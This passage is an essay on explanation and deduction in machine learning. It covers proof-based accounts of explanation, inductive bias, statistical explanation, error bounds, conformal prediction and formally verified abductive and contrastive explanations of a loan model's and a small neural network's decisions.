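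That still leaves the row of ones. Dowek explains it by turning the multiplication round and dividing 111111111 by 9 in the way children learn at school:

| Divide by 9 | Digit of the answer | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 21 | 2 | 3 |
| 31 | 3 | 4 |
| … | … | … |
| 71 | 7 | 8 |
| 81 | 9 | 0 |

If the remainder at some point is *n*, bringing down the next 1 gives 10*n* + 1, which equals 9*n* + (*n* + 1). So the next digit is *n* and the next remainder is *n* + 1, and the digits count upwards. This works only while *n* + 1 is less than 9, because a remainder can't be as large as the divisor. At *n* = 8 we get 81, which is 9 × 9, so the digit is 9 instead of 8 and the division ends with no remainder. The argument explains both the rising digits and the missing 8.

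It also carries over to other number bases. In base five, the digits are 1, 2 and 4, skipping 3, and the multiplier is 4. The number 124 in base five is 39 in base ten, and 39 × 4 = 156, which is 1111 in base five.

### Explanation as a "cut"

Dowek therefore defines an explanation as a proof that first establishes a general statement in a generic way and then applies it to the case. A generic argument treats all cases alike instead of going through them one by one. We could also prove Carroll's trick with nine separate multiplications, but we would then have nine facts that need an explanation.

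Logicians call this pattern a cut. If we can prove a statement *A*[*x*] about *x* without assuming anything special about *x*, the introduction rule lets us conclude "for all *x*, *A*[*x*]". The elimination rule then lets us conclude *A*[*t*] for a particular thing *t*. A proof contains a cut when it uses introduction and then immediately elimination. The cut is a detour, because we could have written *t* in place of *x* from the start and proved *A*[*t*] directly. The direct proof is equally valid but loses the generality. Dowek claims that the detour is what explains the conclusion.

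This may put too much weight on the form of the proof. Removing the cut from Carroll's trick leaves "12345679 × 9 = 111111111; now multiply both sides by 4", and most readers will still notice that any other digit would have worked in place of 4. The explanation seems to depend on readers being able to see the general statement, whether or not the proof writes it out.

Dowek sorts his examples by this definition. The triangle and the guarantor rule have a general statement with a generic proof (for the bank, the proof just cites its rule). The four-colour theorem has a general statement, about 1,482 maps, but no generic proof. The forecast, the cats and dogs and the arbitrary multiplication have no general statement. Dowek admits that the border between the first two groups is blurred. For example, no whole number has the square 1,800, because 42² = 1,764 and 43² = 1,849, so every number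 up to 42 is too small and every number from 43 on is too large. This two-case proof explains well, but it would explain much less if we replaced its first case with 43 separate checks, from 0 to 42. Dowek doesn't think the lack of an exact threshold matters, since we can call a quark microscopic and a whale macroscopic without one.

A harder problem is that computer programs seem to satisfy the definition too easily. A program is itself a general rule, and a run of it applies the rule to one input. Dowek therefore adds that the program must be short and fast enough for a person to follow, which makes explanation a matter of degree. He compares this requirement to a court's duty to provide an interpreter for a defendant who doesn't speak the language. As a possible cut-off, he suggests that the program and its input together should be shorter than the statement they explain. That can't be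 right for decisions. His own example of a good explanation would fail, because "The bank refuses this application" is shorter than the guarantor rule plus the fact that there is no guarantor.

The definition works quite well for the salt example. Dowek holds that a more general intermediate statement makes a proof more explanatory, and "all salt dissolves in water" is more general than "all hexed salt dissolves in water", so the proof that leaves out the hex is more explanatory. But the definition doesn't help with the flagpole. "Every pole is as high as its shadow times the tangent of the sun's angle" is already as general as it could be, so something other than generality has to determine the direction of explanation.

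### Other accounts of explanatory proof

Other philosophers' accounts of explanatory proof also fit the row of fours. Mark Steiner held that such a proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that replacing that thing with a related one changes the proof accordingly and gives a new theorem, as happened when we replaced base ten with base five. For Marc Lange, a proof is explanatory when it traces a striking feature of the theorem to a similar feature of the starting point. This would account for the arbitrary multiplication, since 28,454,668 has no striking feature to trace. Kitcher also applied his unificationism to mathematics.

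These accounts could apply directly to statistical models if Buijsman (2026) is right in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical object. The same model can run on many machines, so it isn't identical with the events on any one chip. Explanations of its outputs should then resemble mathematical explanations more than causal ones. They describe how the output would change if the input were different. Such claims are awkward in pure mathematics, where it makes little sense to ask what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, but we can check them for a model by running it again with the other input.

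Buijsman sees that this brings back the flagpole problem, because mathematical dependence runs both ways. Some explanation methods start from a desired output and compute the smallest change to the input that would produce it. He takes the direction of explanation from the order of the calculation, since every machine that runs the model has to use the earlier values to compute the later ones. If an engineer overwrites the output, the input doesn't change. This also resolves the case of the auditor who deduced the applicant's job from her score, since the model used her job to compute the score and not the reverse.

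Some explanations in this field have no such order. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease. A theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan implies that, except in special cases such as a perfect test, any test that estimates people's risk must have at least one of three faults: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other, or it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other. We can explain why a particular test has one of these faults by citing the theorem, which constrains all such tests, however they calculate risk. The theorem is a general statement with a generic proof, much as Dowek wants. Buijsman accepts that the direction of such explanations must have a different source.

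Buijsman's view works less well where the machine departs from the mathematics. Rounding can cause a chip to compute a total below the lender's cut-off for an applicant whose exact total is above it. She is then refused, but a mathematical account of the lender's function would explain an approval. Buijsman allows for such departures by assuming that the machine works without faults, but this assumption doesn't cover rounding, which isn't a fault. In most cases the difference will be negligible, and then his view seems to suit the applicant's question better than an account of electrical signals would.

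### Two questions to ask of a derivation

A derivation that follows the model's own calculation forwards already runs in the right direction for an explanation. The remaining questions are whether it passes through a general statement that a person can grasp (generality) and whether it cites only what matters to the contrast in question (relevance).

The ten lines about the loan do well on generality, because most people can grasp a formula with three weights. They do less well on relevance. They mention that the applicant has no long credit history, although the model would have approved her with one too. A better derivation starts by proving that the model approves *every* applicant with a guarantor and a permanent job. These two features add 4 and a credit history can't subtract anything, so the total is at least 1.5. Then it notes that she has both. The proof is generic, it leaves out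 the credit history, and neither of the two remaining features would be enough alone. (Computer scientists call such a minimal set of feature values an abductive explanation.)

The mammogram derivation meets neither standard well. Its general statement is the entire network, which is not a rule that any radiologist or engineer can grasp. It also cites every pixel of the image, including pixels that could have differed without changing the grade.

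## Can the truth of a prediction be deduced from data?

The derivations from the model's weights had no premise about repayment, so they couldn't show whether the loan applicant will repay. The lender's records of past loans do contain facts about repayment, so perhaps they can supply the missing premise.

### What five past loans leave open

Suppose that a borrower's three yes/no answers completely determine whether she repays, which is the most favorable case for deduction. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of borrower, and the lender has seen five of them.

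| Guarantor | Permanent job | Long credit history | Past loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | defaulted |
| no | no | yes | defaulted |
| yes | no | no | defaulted |
| no | yes | no | defaulted |
| yes | yes | yes | repaid |
| yes | yes | no | none (our applicant) |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| no | yes | yes | none |

A labelling assigns "repays" or "defaults" to each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Only 2³ = 8 of them agree with the five loans. In four of these our applicant repays, and in the other four she defaults. The split is the same for the other two unseen kinds. So the records entail neither that she will repay nor that she won't.

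More records don't let a lender deduce the outcome for a kind of borrower it hasn't seen. With seven of the eight kinds on file, two labellings remain, and they disagree about the eighth. A lender that asks 30 yes/no questions has more than a billion possible kinds of borrower, so many of its applicants will be of a kind it has never seen. The count of labellings also assumes that the three answers settle repayment, a premise that isn't in the records. Without it, the lender can't deduce the outcome even for a familiar kind of borrower, because someone may default although another person with the same answers repaid.

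### The missing premise

A learner, meaning a procedure that turns past cases into answers about new ones, has to choose among the eight labellings anyway. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell suggested treating whatever guides the choice as an unstated premise. He called it the learner's inductive bias, *B*, and defined it by a deduction:

(*B* ∧ *D* ∧ *x*) ⊢ *L*(*x*, *D*)  for every input *x*

*D* is the training data, *x* is the new input and *L*(*x*, *D*) is the learner's answer. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means "entails". In Riddle's (1998) lecture notes, the bias is any minimal set of assertions that makes this entailment hold for every true labelling and every set of training examples.

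Riddle's example is the Candidate-Elimination algorithm, which starts from a set of candidate rules, discards those that don't fit the data, and makes a prediction only when all the remaining rules agree. Its bias is the assumption that the true rule is in the starting set. If that set contains all 256 labellings, the algorithm can never make a prediction for an unseen kind of borrower, because half of the remaining labellings always give one label and half give the other.

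Admitting only rules of the same form as the lender's model, a weighted sum with a cut-off, doesn't narrow the choice here. Only 104 of the 256 labellings have this form, but they include all eight that fit the five loans. For example, if each answer has weight 1 and the constant is −2.5, the rule fits all five loans and predicts that our applicant defaults. With a constant of −1.5, it still fits all five but predicts that she repays. So a learner that gives a definite answer about her must also have a bias in how its training program chooses between weights that fit equally well.

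With *B* among the premises, the learner's answer follows by a valid deduction. Validity is easy to get this way, since even a learner that predicts default for everyone has a *B* that makes its answers follow. "Everyone the model approves repays" was a crude premise of the same sort. The deduction is sound only if *B* is true.

### When one example is enough

Sometimes people can state a *B* and have good reasons for it. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, studied inferences from a single case. In their example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Ford Mustang with the same engine and trim. If one car is worth about $3,500, that is a good reason to think the other is too. But if one is red, nobody should conclude that the other is too. The two inferences have the same form, so background knowledge has to account for the difference.

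Davies and Russell identify it as a *determination*. A car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value, but they don't determine its colour. In the simplest case, features *F* determine a feature *G* if

for all *x* and *y*: if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*)

This premise and the price of one car together entail the price of the other. "Every such car is worth $3,500" would also make the inference valid, but it would make the first car unnecessary. Davies and Russell want a premise that gives the answer only when combined with the example, and a determination is such a premise. We can know that cars of the same type and condition have the same value before we know what that value is.

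Russell's *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* describes a traveller who meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian, and concludes at once that all Italians speak Italian. His name is Giuseppe, but she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. The first generalisation is valid because she has the determination "nationality determines language" as a premise, and she has no such premise about names.

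A determination would also settle the loan case. Suppose the answers about a guarantor and a permanent job together determine repayment. The borrower with three yes answers repaid, and our applicant gave the same two answers, so she will repay. This premise leaves only one of the eight labellings. The other two unseen kinds of borrower must default, because a borrower with only a guarantor and a borrower with only a job both defaulted. The lender's model approves these two unseen kinds, with totals of 0.5, so its bias must differ from this premise, although both give the same prediction for our applicant.

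The premise about guarantors and jobs is almost certainly false. Two borrowers who both have a guarantor and a job refute it if one repaid and the other defaulted, and any large lender will have such pairs on file. Past loans can refute a determination, but they can't prove one that also covers future borrowers. Davies and Russell admit that even nationality determines native language only "with a few exceptions", and a single exception makes the traveller's deduction unsound. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) later proposes a statistical counterpart to determination, called uniformity, for reasoning with probabilities.

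The traveller believes that nationality determines language because people in other countries mostly share a language with their compatriots. Russell wants learning programs to support their generalisations in the same way, with wider regularities that have their own instances. Those regularities need support too, and he accepts that the series of justifications ends in "an unjustifiable, naked principle of enumerative induction", which means generalising from observed cases without further justification.

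### Who vouches for the premise?

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, are often read as showing that no bias is better justified than any other. The eight remaining labellings show how they work. Any learner has to guess a label for each of the three unseen kinds of borrower. Whatever it guesses, one labelling makes all three guesses right, three labellings make one guess wrong, three make two wrong, and one makes all three wrong. The average over the eight labellings is one and a half mistakes, the same as for tossing a coin. A sensible learner therefore has the same average as one that predicts the opposite of every pattern in the data.

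David Wolpert, who proved many of these theorems, concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". For instance, data scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, where they hold back part of the data and pick the method that does best on it. In Wolpert's view, they would have as much formal justification for anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two hypothetical scientists who choose hypotheses by different procedures, and finds no a priori basis for preferring either one's hypothesis.

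The best answer I can reconstruct from the literature comes from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, who object to the averaging. Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that the next unseen kind of borrower is as likely to default as to repay, however many loans we have seen. This assumes that learning is impossible, so the weighting is not neutral, and it's no surprise that all learners are then equally bad. Wolpert holds that anyone who uses a learner must first show that it suits the world, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the equal weights.

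They keep a weaker result that needs no weights. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well, so no single *B* is good everywhere. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a review of the field, states that the only chance for learning is to exclude the artificial cases in which it is impossible. Excluding those cases means making an assumption about the world.

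Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare this with David Hume's argument about induction. Hume pointed out that past patterns could stop without contradiction, so logic alone can't show that they will continue. If we appeal instead to how well such inferences have worked in the past, we assume what we wanted to show. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume was wrong to infer, from the fact that every inductive inference needs some assumption, that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A lender needs assumptions about borrowers, and it can examine those with the help of other assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that Sober's view still leaves a regress, since each assumption calls for a further one, but it describes much better how people argue about a credit model.

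They also propose a different picture of learners. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Bayesian methods are the clearest case, because their output is undefined without a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to the candidate rules. Mathematicians can prove that a method does well *relative to* the model, but the user has to justify the model itself.

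This meets the deductive ideal's requirement that the explainer state every premise, but it doesn't make the premise true. The lender can check a weight by opening a file, but it can't check an assumption about future borrowers that way. With a large neural network, nobody can even write out the whole bias in a useful form, because so much of it depends on the details of training.

### A sound prediction may not explain

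If the lender did have a true *B*, it could soundly deduce that the applicant will repay. The deduction would give the loan officer grounds for believing that she will repay, but it might not explain why she does. For example, a long credit history may go with repayment only because careful people tend to have long histories and to repay their loans, much as a falling barometer goes with a storm without causing it.

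An ensemble of 32 neural networks, trained on past weather with almost no meteorology built in, made forecasts only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather centre. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart argues that someone who learns from such a network that it will rain understands why only if the network contains an explanation that she can use and has reason to accept. Scientists typically don't know whether a network contains such an explanation. Beisbart allows that they can still use networks as tools in a longer investigation that finds explanations.

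### From 82 per cent of applicants to this one

Borrowers who give the same answers don't all behave alike, so many models return a probability instead of a verdict. The lender's model can do this if we apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), to its total *t*, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

| Yes answers | Total | Probability of repaying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all three | 2.5 | 0.92 |
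| guarantor and job (our applicant) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| credit history and one of the other two | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| guarantor only, or job only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| credit history only | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| none | −2.5 | 0.08 |

We can deduce from the model's weights that it returns 0.82 for our applicant. The claim that 82% of applicants like her repay is about the world, and the lender can test it against its records. Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't follow that *she* will repay, because the 18% who default gave the same answers.

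It is tempting to conclude instead that she will *probably* repay. Hempel's account of inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation shows why this isn't an ordinary conclusion either. In Hempel's example, John Jones has recovered from a streptococcal infection, and someone explains this by his treatment with penicillin:

1. The probability of recovery from a severe streptococcal infection treated with penicillin is close to 1.
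2. Jones had such an infection and received penicillin.
3. (makes practically certain) Jones recovered.

Hempel puts "makes practically certain" beside the line that separates premises from conclusion, rather than in the conclusion, because the phrase describes how strongly the premises support Jones's recovery. He argues that "Jones will almost certainly recover" is neither true nor false by itself, since the same recovery can be very likely on one body of evidence and unlikely on another. When a deduction has true premises, we can detach its conclusion and use it as a premise for the next step. We can't detach the prediction about Jones this way, so a chain of valid deductions can't simply continue from it.

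### Two true laws with opposite conclusions

Now suppose that Jones's bacteria were resistant to penicillin. Among patients with resistant bacteria, the probability of *not* recovering is close to 1. Two arguments then have true premises, but one makes it practically certain that Jones recovers and the other that he doesn't. Hempel calls this the ambiguity of I-S explanation. In another of his examples, he is surprised by a warm and sunny 27 November at Stanford. Someone tells him that 95% of November days there are warm and sunny. But the day before was cold and rainy, and he supposes that only 20% of the days that follow such days are warm and sunny.

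Such a conflict can't arise in deduction, because two sound arguments never have opposite conclusions. Hempel finds the statistical case disquieting because we might have an explanation ready whichever way things turn out.

The lender could easily face the same problem. Perhaps 82% of applicants with a guarantor and a permanent job repay, but our applicant's employer has just announced that it is closing. It can also be true that only 30% of applicants in that position repay.

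Hempel's remedy is the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, an I-S explanation must use the probability for the narrowest class we know the case belongs to, or for a wider class with the same probability. He illustrates this with 10 milligrams of radon, which has a half-life of 3.82 days. After 7.64 days, between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams will almost certainly be left. We may ignore the temperature and pressure, which don't affect the decay. But if someone measured 2.7 milligrams an hour before the end, we can't ignore that, because a drop to 2.6 milligrams or less in an hour is very improbable. *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness* (Hempel, 1968) revised the wording of the requirement to repair a defect that Richard Grandy had noticed.

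The remedy makes I-S explanations depend on what people know at the time. A good explanation of Jones's recovery stops being acceptable once a laboratory reports that his bacteria were resistant. Hempel and Oppenheim had required true premises in D-N explanations to prevent this.

If a lender knows hundreds of things about an applicant, she may be the only member of her narrowest class, so there is no repayment rate to look up. A statistical model estimates the rate instead, for example by assuming that each feature adds a fixed amount to the total. This assumption is part of the model's inductive bias, so a prediction specific to her depends on *B* again.

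### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that accepting every statement whose probability passes a threshold can lead to a contradiction. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough to accept that ticket 1 will lose, we must accept the same about every other ticket. Together these statements entail that no ticket wins, but we know that one does.

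The same thing happens with loans. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.82 probability of repaying, and the lender concludes of each that she will repay. Together, these conclusions entail that all 100 will repay. If the repayments are independent, the probability of that is 0.82¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

We can always join the conclusions of sound deductions with "and", because each one is true. Hempel noted that I-S explanations lack this property and called them nonconjunctive. Long chains of merely probable steps have a similar problem. If each of ten steps has a 95% probability of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the probability that all ten are right is only about 60%. A deductive derivation with billions of lines is as reliable as one with ten, as long as nobody has made a mistake in writing it.

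One way to avoid the contradiction is to raise the threshold for accepting a statement, but a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction at any threshold below 1. Another is to stop combining accepted statements into one, which means giving up a basic rule of deduction. A third is to keep the probability of 0.82 and never accept that the applicant will repay. This suits a lender, who can use the probability to set an interest rate without deciding whether she will repay.

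### Explaining without deducing the event

Salmon gave up the idea that a statistical explanation has to make the event probable. In the account he set out in Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, an explanation isn't an argument at all, but a collection of relevant facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who explains why a patient recovered quickly from a streptococcal infection gives three pieces of information:

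- the probability of quick recovery among all patients with the infection
- a division of the patients into groups with different probabilities, such that no further factor would change the probability within a group
- the group to which this patient belongs

If penicillin helps only against non-resistant bacteria, and nothing else matters, there are just two groups: treated patients with non-resistant bacteria, and everyone else.

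The table of repayment probabilities looks a lot like such an explanation, but it isn't one. It divides the eight kinds of borrower into six groups, and our applicant is in the second. It would qualify only if nothing else affected repayment within a group, and her employer's closure shows that something else does.

On Salmon's account, the same information explains why she repaid or why she defaulted, whichever happened. He accepted this because he thought that when a process really is a matter of chance, we understand its improbable results just as well as its probable ones, since nothing further distinguishes the two. Beisbart finds the account implausible because it denies that explanations are arguments. It does give up the fourth requirement of the deductive ideal, that the last line be what the question was about.

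Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, keeps the deduction but changes its conclusion. In an example from Railton's later work, a nucleus of uranium-238 emits an alpha particle:

1. Every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λτ) of emitting an alpha particle during an interval of length τ, unless it is exposed to radiation. (λ is a constant for this kind of nucleus.)
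2. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and it wasn't exposed to radiation.
3. So it had that probability of emitting an alpha particle during the interval.

A full explanation also derives line 1 from quantum physics and ends with a remark in brackets that the nucleus did decay, which isn't a conclusion of the deduction. Lines 1 to 3 are a valid deduction even though the probability of decay within one year is about 1 in 6 billion, so no argument could show that the decay was to be expected.

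Railton also avoids Hempel's ambiguity. His law assigns a chance of decay to *every* nucleus of this kind, and doesn't just state how often such nuclei decay. If another law assigned a different chance to some of the same nuclei, the two laws would contradict each other, so at least one would be false. We therefore don't need a rule about the narrowest class.

A Railton-style derivation for the loan would be: every applicant with a total of 1.5 has a 0.82 chance of repaying; she has a total of 1.5; so she has a 0.82 chance of repaying. (She did repay.) The deduction is valid, but the law in its first premise is almost certainly false. Railton's account applies only to objective chances, which belong to the physical process. The 0.82 depends on what the lender happened to ask, and it changes when we learn that her employer is closing. The lender can, however, soundly deduce that its model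 assigns her 0.82.

### What test data do entail

Some claims that reach beyond the training data do follow by valid deduction, but they concern rates and procedures. Suppose the lender freezes its model and tries it on 1,000 past loans that it didn't use for training. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem of probability theory, limits how far the error rate in the test is likely to be from the true error rate, meaning the rate in the whole population from which the loans come. For *n* test cases and any margin ε,

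P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

With *n* = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.05 when ε is about 0.043. So, with probability at least 95%, the two rates differ by less than 4.3 percentage points. If the model is wrong about 150 of the 1,000 loans, the lender can report an error rate of 15%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. Researchers tested the breast-density network on 8,977 mammograms, so the margin around its 77% agreement with the expert is about 1.4 points.

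The theorem holds for any model, however complicated, and it needs no assumption about the form of the true rule. It is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. In a world where learning is impossible, the test would simply show an error rate near one half. But the deduction does need some premises:

- The test cases are independent of one another. A recession that hits many borrowers at once would violate this.
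- They come from the same population as future applicants. This is doubtful for a lender, which never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.
- Nobody used the test cases to choose or adjust the model.

Even when all of this is true, we know only that at least 95% of such tests would give a range that contains the true error rate. It doesn't follow that this lender's range, 10.7% to 19.3%, contains it, just as it doesn't follow from "82% of such applicants repay" that this one will. We also can't deduce anything definite about our applicant from an average error rate. A model that is wrong about 15% of borrowers overall could be wrong about half of those whose employers are closing.

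Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee about a single case. It gives a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the lender has 99 past loans that it made before it had the model and didn't use for training. It gives each loan a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to what actually happened. A loan to a borrower with our applicant's answers scores 0.18 if she repaid and 0.82 if she defaulted. The lender takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its cut-off. For a new applicant, the set contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

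The set is guaranteed to contain the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%. The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th (with ties broken at random), so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90/100. Whenever it is, it doesn't exceed the cut-off, so the true outcome is in the set. The proof doesn't assume that the model is good, but a bad model gives sets that are too large to be useful.

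Suppose the cut-off is 0.62. Our applicant's set then contains only "repays", since "defaults" would score 0.82. But the 90% is an average over all applicants. Those with a total of 0.5 get both outcomes in their set, which can't be wrong, so other applicants' sets can be wrong more often without lowering the average below 90%. If the model's 0.82 probability of repayment is accurate, the set is wrong for 18% of the applicants with our applicant's answers, nearly twice the overall 10%.

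The lender could fix this by calculating the cut-off only from past borrowers who gave the same three answers as her. About 18% of them defaulted, so the 90th smallest of 99 scores would almost certainly be 0.82. Her set would then contain both "repays" and "defaults", so it would be certain to include the true outcome, but the loan officer would learn nothing from it.

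## Can a short deduction about a model's decision be found?

We can deduce the lender's model's verdicts from its weights, though we can't deduce anything about repayment from the model. But it is difficult to find a derivation of a verdict that people can use. The ten-line derivation of our applicant's approval mentions her credit history, which made no difference, and the derivation for a mammogram has 3.6 billion lines. For the loan, we already have a better derivation, which starts from the rule that any applicant with a guarantor and a permanent job is approved. We could read that rule off four parameters. Computer scientists have written programs that search for such rules in models whose parameters a reader can't interpret.

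### Two kinds of minimal set

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the applicant's answers and *x*′ for any possible set of answers. A set *S* of features is *sufficient* for her verdict if

for every *x*′: if *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for each feature *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

In other words, anyone who shares those answers gets the same verdict, whatever the other answers are. The set of all features is trivially sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we drop any one of its features. To find our applicant's, we fix some of her answers and let the others turn out as badly as possible:

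| Fixed answers | Worst total | Approval guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| guarantor, job | 1.5 | yes |
| guarantor, credit history | −0.5 | no |
| job, credit history | −0.5 | no |
| guarantor | −0.5 | no |
| job | −0.5 | no |
| credit history | −2.5 | no |

The only abductive explanation of her verdict is the guarantor and the job together, which doesn't include her credit history. The name comes from abduction, the search for a hypothesis that would entail a known fact. But once a program has found the explanation, the verdict follows from it by ordinary deduction.

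A contrastive explanation is a set *C* of features whose change can alter the verdict:

there is an *x*′ with *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for each feature *i* outside *C*, and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Again, *C* counts only if no smaller part of it is enough. Our applicant has two contrastive explanations, the guarantor alone and the job alone, because removing either one lowers her total to −0.5. These sets explain why the model approved her rather than refusing her. They are also close to the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling a customer how far different data would have changed her result.

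### Each kind determines the other

A set *hits* a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. Our applicant's abductive explanation {guarantor, job} hits both {guarantor} and {job}, and dropping either feature would make it miss one of them. Conversely, {guarantor} and {job} are the two minimal sets that hit {guarantor, job}.

This works for every model. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, we could keep the set fixed, change only the features in that explanation, and get a different verdict, which contradicts sufficiency. If a set is not sufficient, some change to features outside it alters the verdict, and those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set. So the sufficient sets are exactly those that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the abductive explanations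 are the minimal sufficient sets. The same argument works with abductive and contrastive explanations exchanged.

A second applicant answers yes to all three questions and scores 2.5. The model would still approve her if any one answer were no, but not if any two were. Her abductive explanations are therefore {guarantor, job}, {guarantor, credit history} and {job, credit history}, and her contrastive explanations are the same three pairs, each of which shares an answer with each of the other two.

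All three explanations are correct, so the lender can choose which to give her. If it would rather not discuss guarantors, it can truthfully cite her job and credit history. Listing every minimal set is easy here, but soon becomes impractical as the number of questions grows. If a model approves anyone with at least 12 yes answers out of 24, an applicant with 24 yes answers has 2,704,156 abductive explanations, even though the rule fits in one short sentence. The lender's model also follows a short rule, approving exactly the applicants with at least two yes answers. That rule explains both applicants' approvals better than any list of sets, but the search for minimal sets doesn't produce it.

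The three sets also differ in how much they guarantee. The lender gives the second applicant a 0.92 probability of repayment. Anyone who shares her guarantor and job gets at least 0.82, while someone who shares only her guarantor and credit history may get as little as 0.62. If an explanation must guarantee a probability above 0.8, and not just the same verdict, only {guarantor, job} qualifies.

### Freeing one feature at a time

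The standard way to find an abductive explanation is a deletion algorithm, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, set out as follows:

1. Start with every feature fixed at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, and use a verifier to determine whether the output can now change. (A verifier is a program that proves or refutes a statement about a model over a whole region of inputs.)
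3. If the output can't change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature again.
4. Do the same with the next feature, until each has had its turn.

For our first applicant, freeing the guarantor allows a refusal, so we keep the guarantor fixed. We keep the job fixed for the same reason. Freeing the credit history can't change the output, so we leave it free. One pass through the features is enough because freed features stay free, so if freeing a feature could change the output when we tried it, it still could at the end.

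For the second applicant, the result depends on the order in which we test the features. If we test the guarantor first, we drop it and end up with {job, credit history}, but if we start with the credit history, we end up with {guarantor, job}. Her case also shows why a program can't save time by testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass. Each of her three features passes on its own, but with all three free, the model can refuse her.

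The algorithm would have removed the birth-control pills from the explanation of why John Jones didn't get pregnant. If we free the premise about the pills and keep "male" fixed, he still can't get pregnant, so the pills are unnecessary. If we free his sex and keep the pills, pregnancy becomes possible, because the pill occasionally fails. Logic alone couldn't exclude an irrelevant premise, but this procedure can, because it checks whether the conclusion still holds without it.

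A minimal set needn't be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three features in which the first alone is a minimal set, and so are the second and third together. The deletion algorithm needs one query per feature and may return either set. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding the smallest set for an ordinary network can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

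### What a verifier does with a network

For three yes/no questions, the verifier can simply try all eight combinations. Brightness values or incomes vary continuously, so it has to reason about them instead. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ lie between 0 and 4, and it has two hidden units:

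- *a*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₃)
- *a*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃)

The first class scores *a*₁ − 4*a*₂ and the second scores −*a*₁ + 4*a*₂. The network returns the class with the higher score, or the first if they tie. For the input (1, 1, 3), *a*₁ is 5 and *a*₂ is 0, so the first class scores 5, the second scores −5, and the network returns the first.

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a program writes down the network's equations, the ranges of the inputs and the fixed values. It adds the claim that the network predicts the other class and passes everything to a solver. If the solver finds numbers that satisfy all these conditions, they are a counterexample. If it proves that no such numbers exist, it has shown by contradiction that the set is sufficient.

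If we fix *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₃ = 3, the second unit's total is *x*₂ − 4, which is never above 0, so *a*₂ is 0 and the first class wins whatever *x*₂ is. If we fix only *x*₃ = 3, the total is *x*₂ − *x*₁ − 3, which can be positive or negative, so the solver considers two cases. If the total isn't positive, the first class wins as before. If it is positive, the second class wins whenever 4(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − 3) is more than 2*x*₁ + 3. This happens when *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 4, because 4 is more than 3, so *x*₃ = 3 isn't sufficient by itself. The value *x*₁ = 1 isn't sufficient by itself either, as the input (1, 4, 0) shows. The two values together are therefore an abductive explanation.

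The solver works with exact numbers, but a real chip rounds, so the proof is about a slightly idealised network. On a real chip, an input very close to the boundary between two classes could be an exception. Kolárik and colleagues mention that solvers can also reason about rounded arithmetic, but doing so soundly is much harder.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Each unit whose input can be on either side of 0 can double the number of cases, so *n* such units give up to 2ⁿ cases. A unit that computes max(0, *z*) is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). In the worst case, the number of cases for a network with 230,000 ReLUs has about 69,000 digits.

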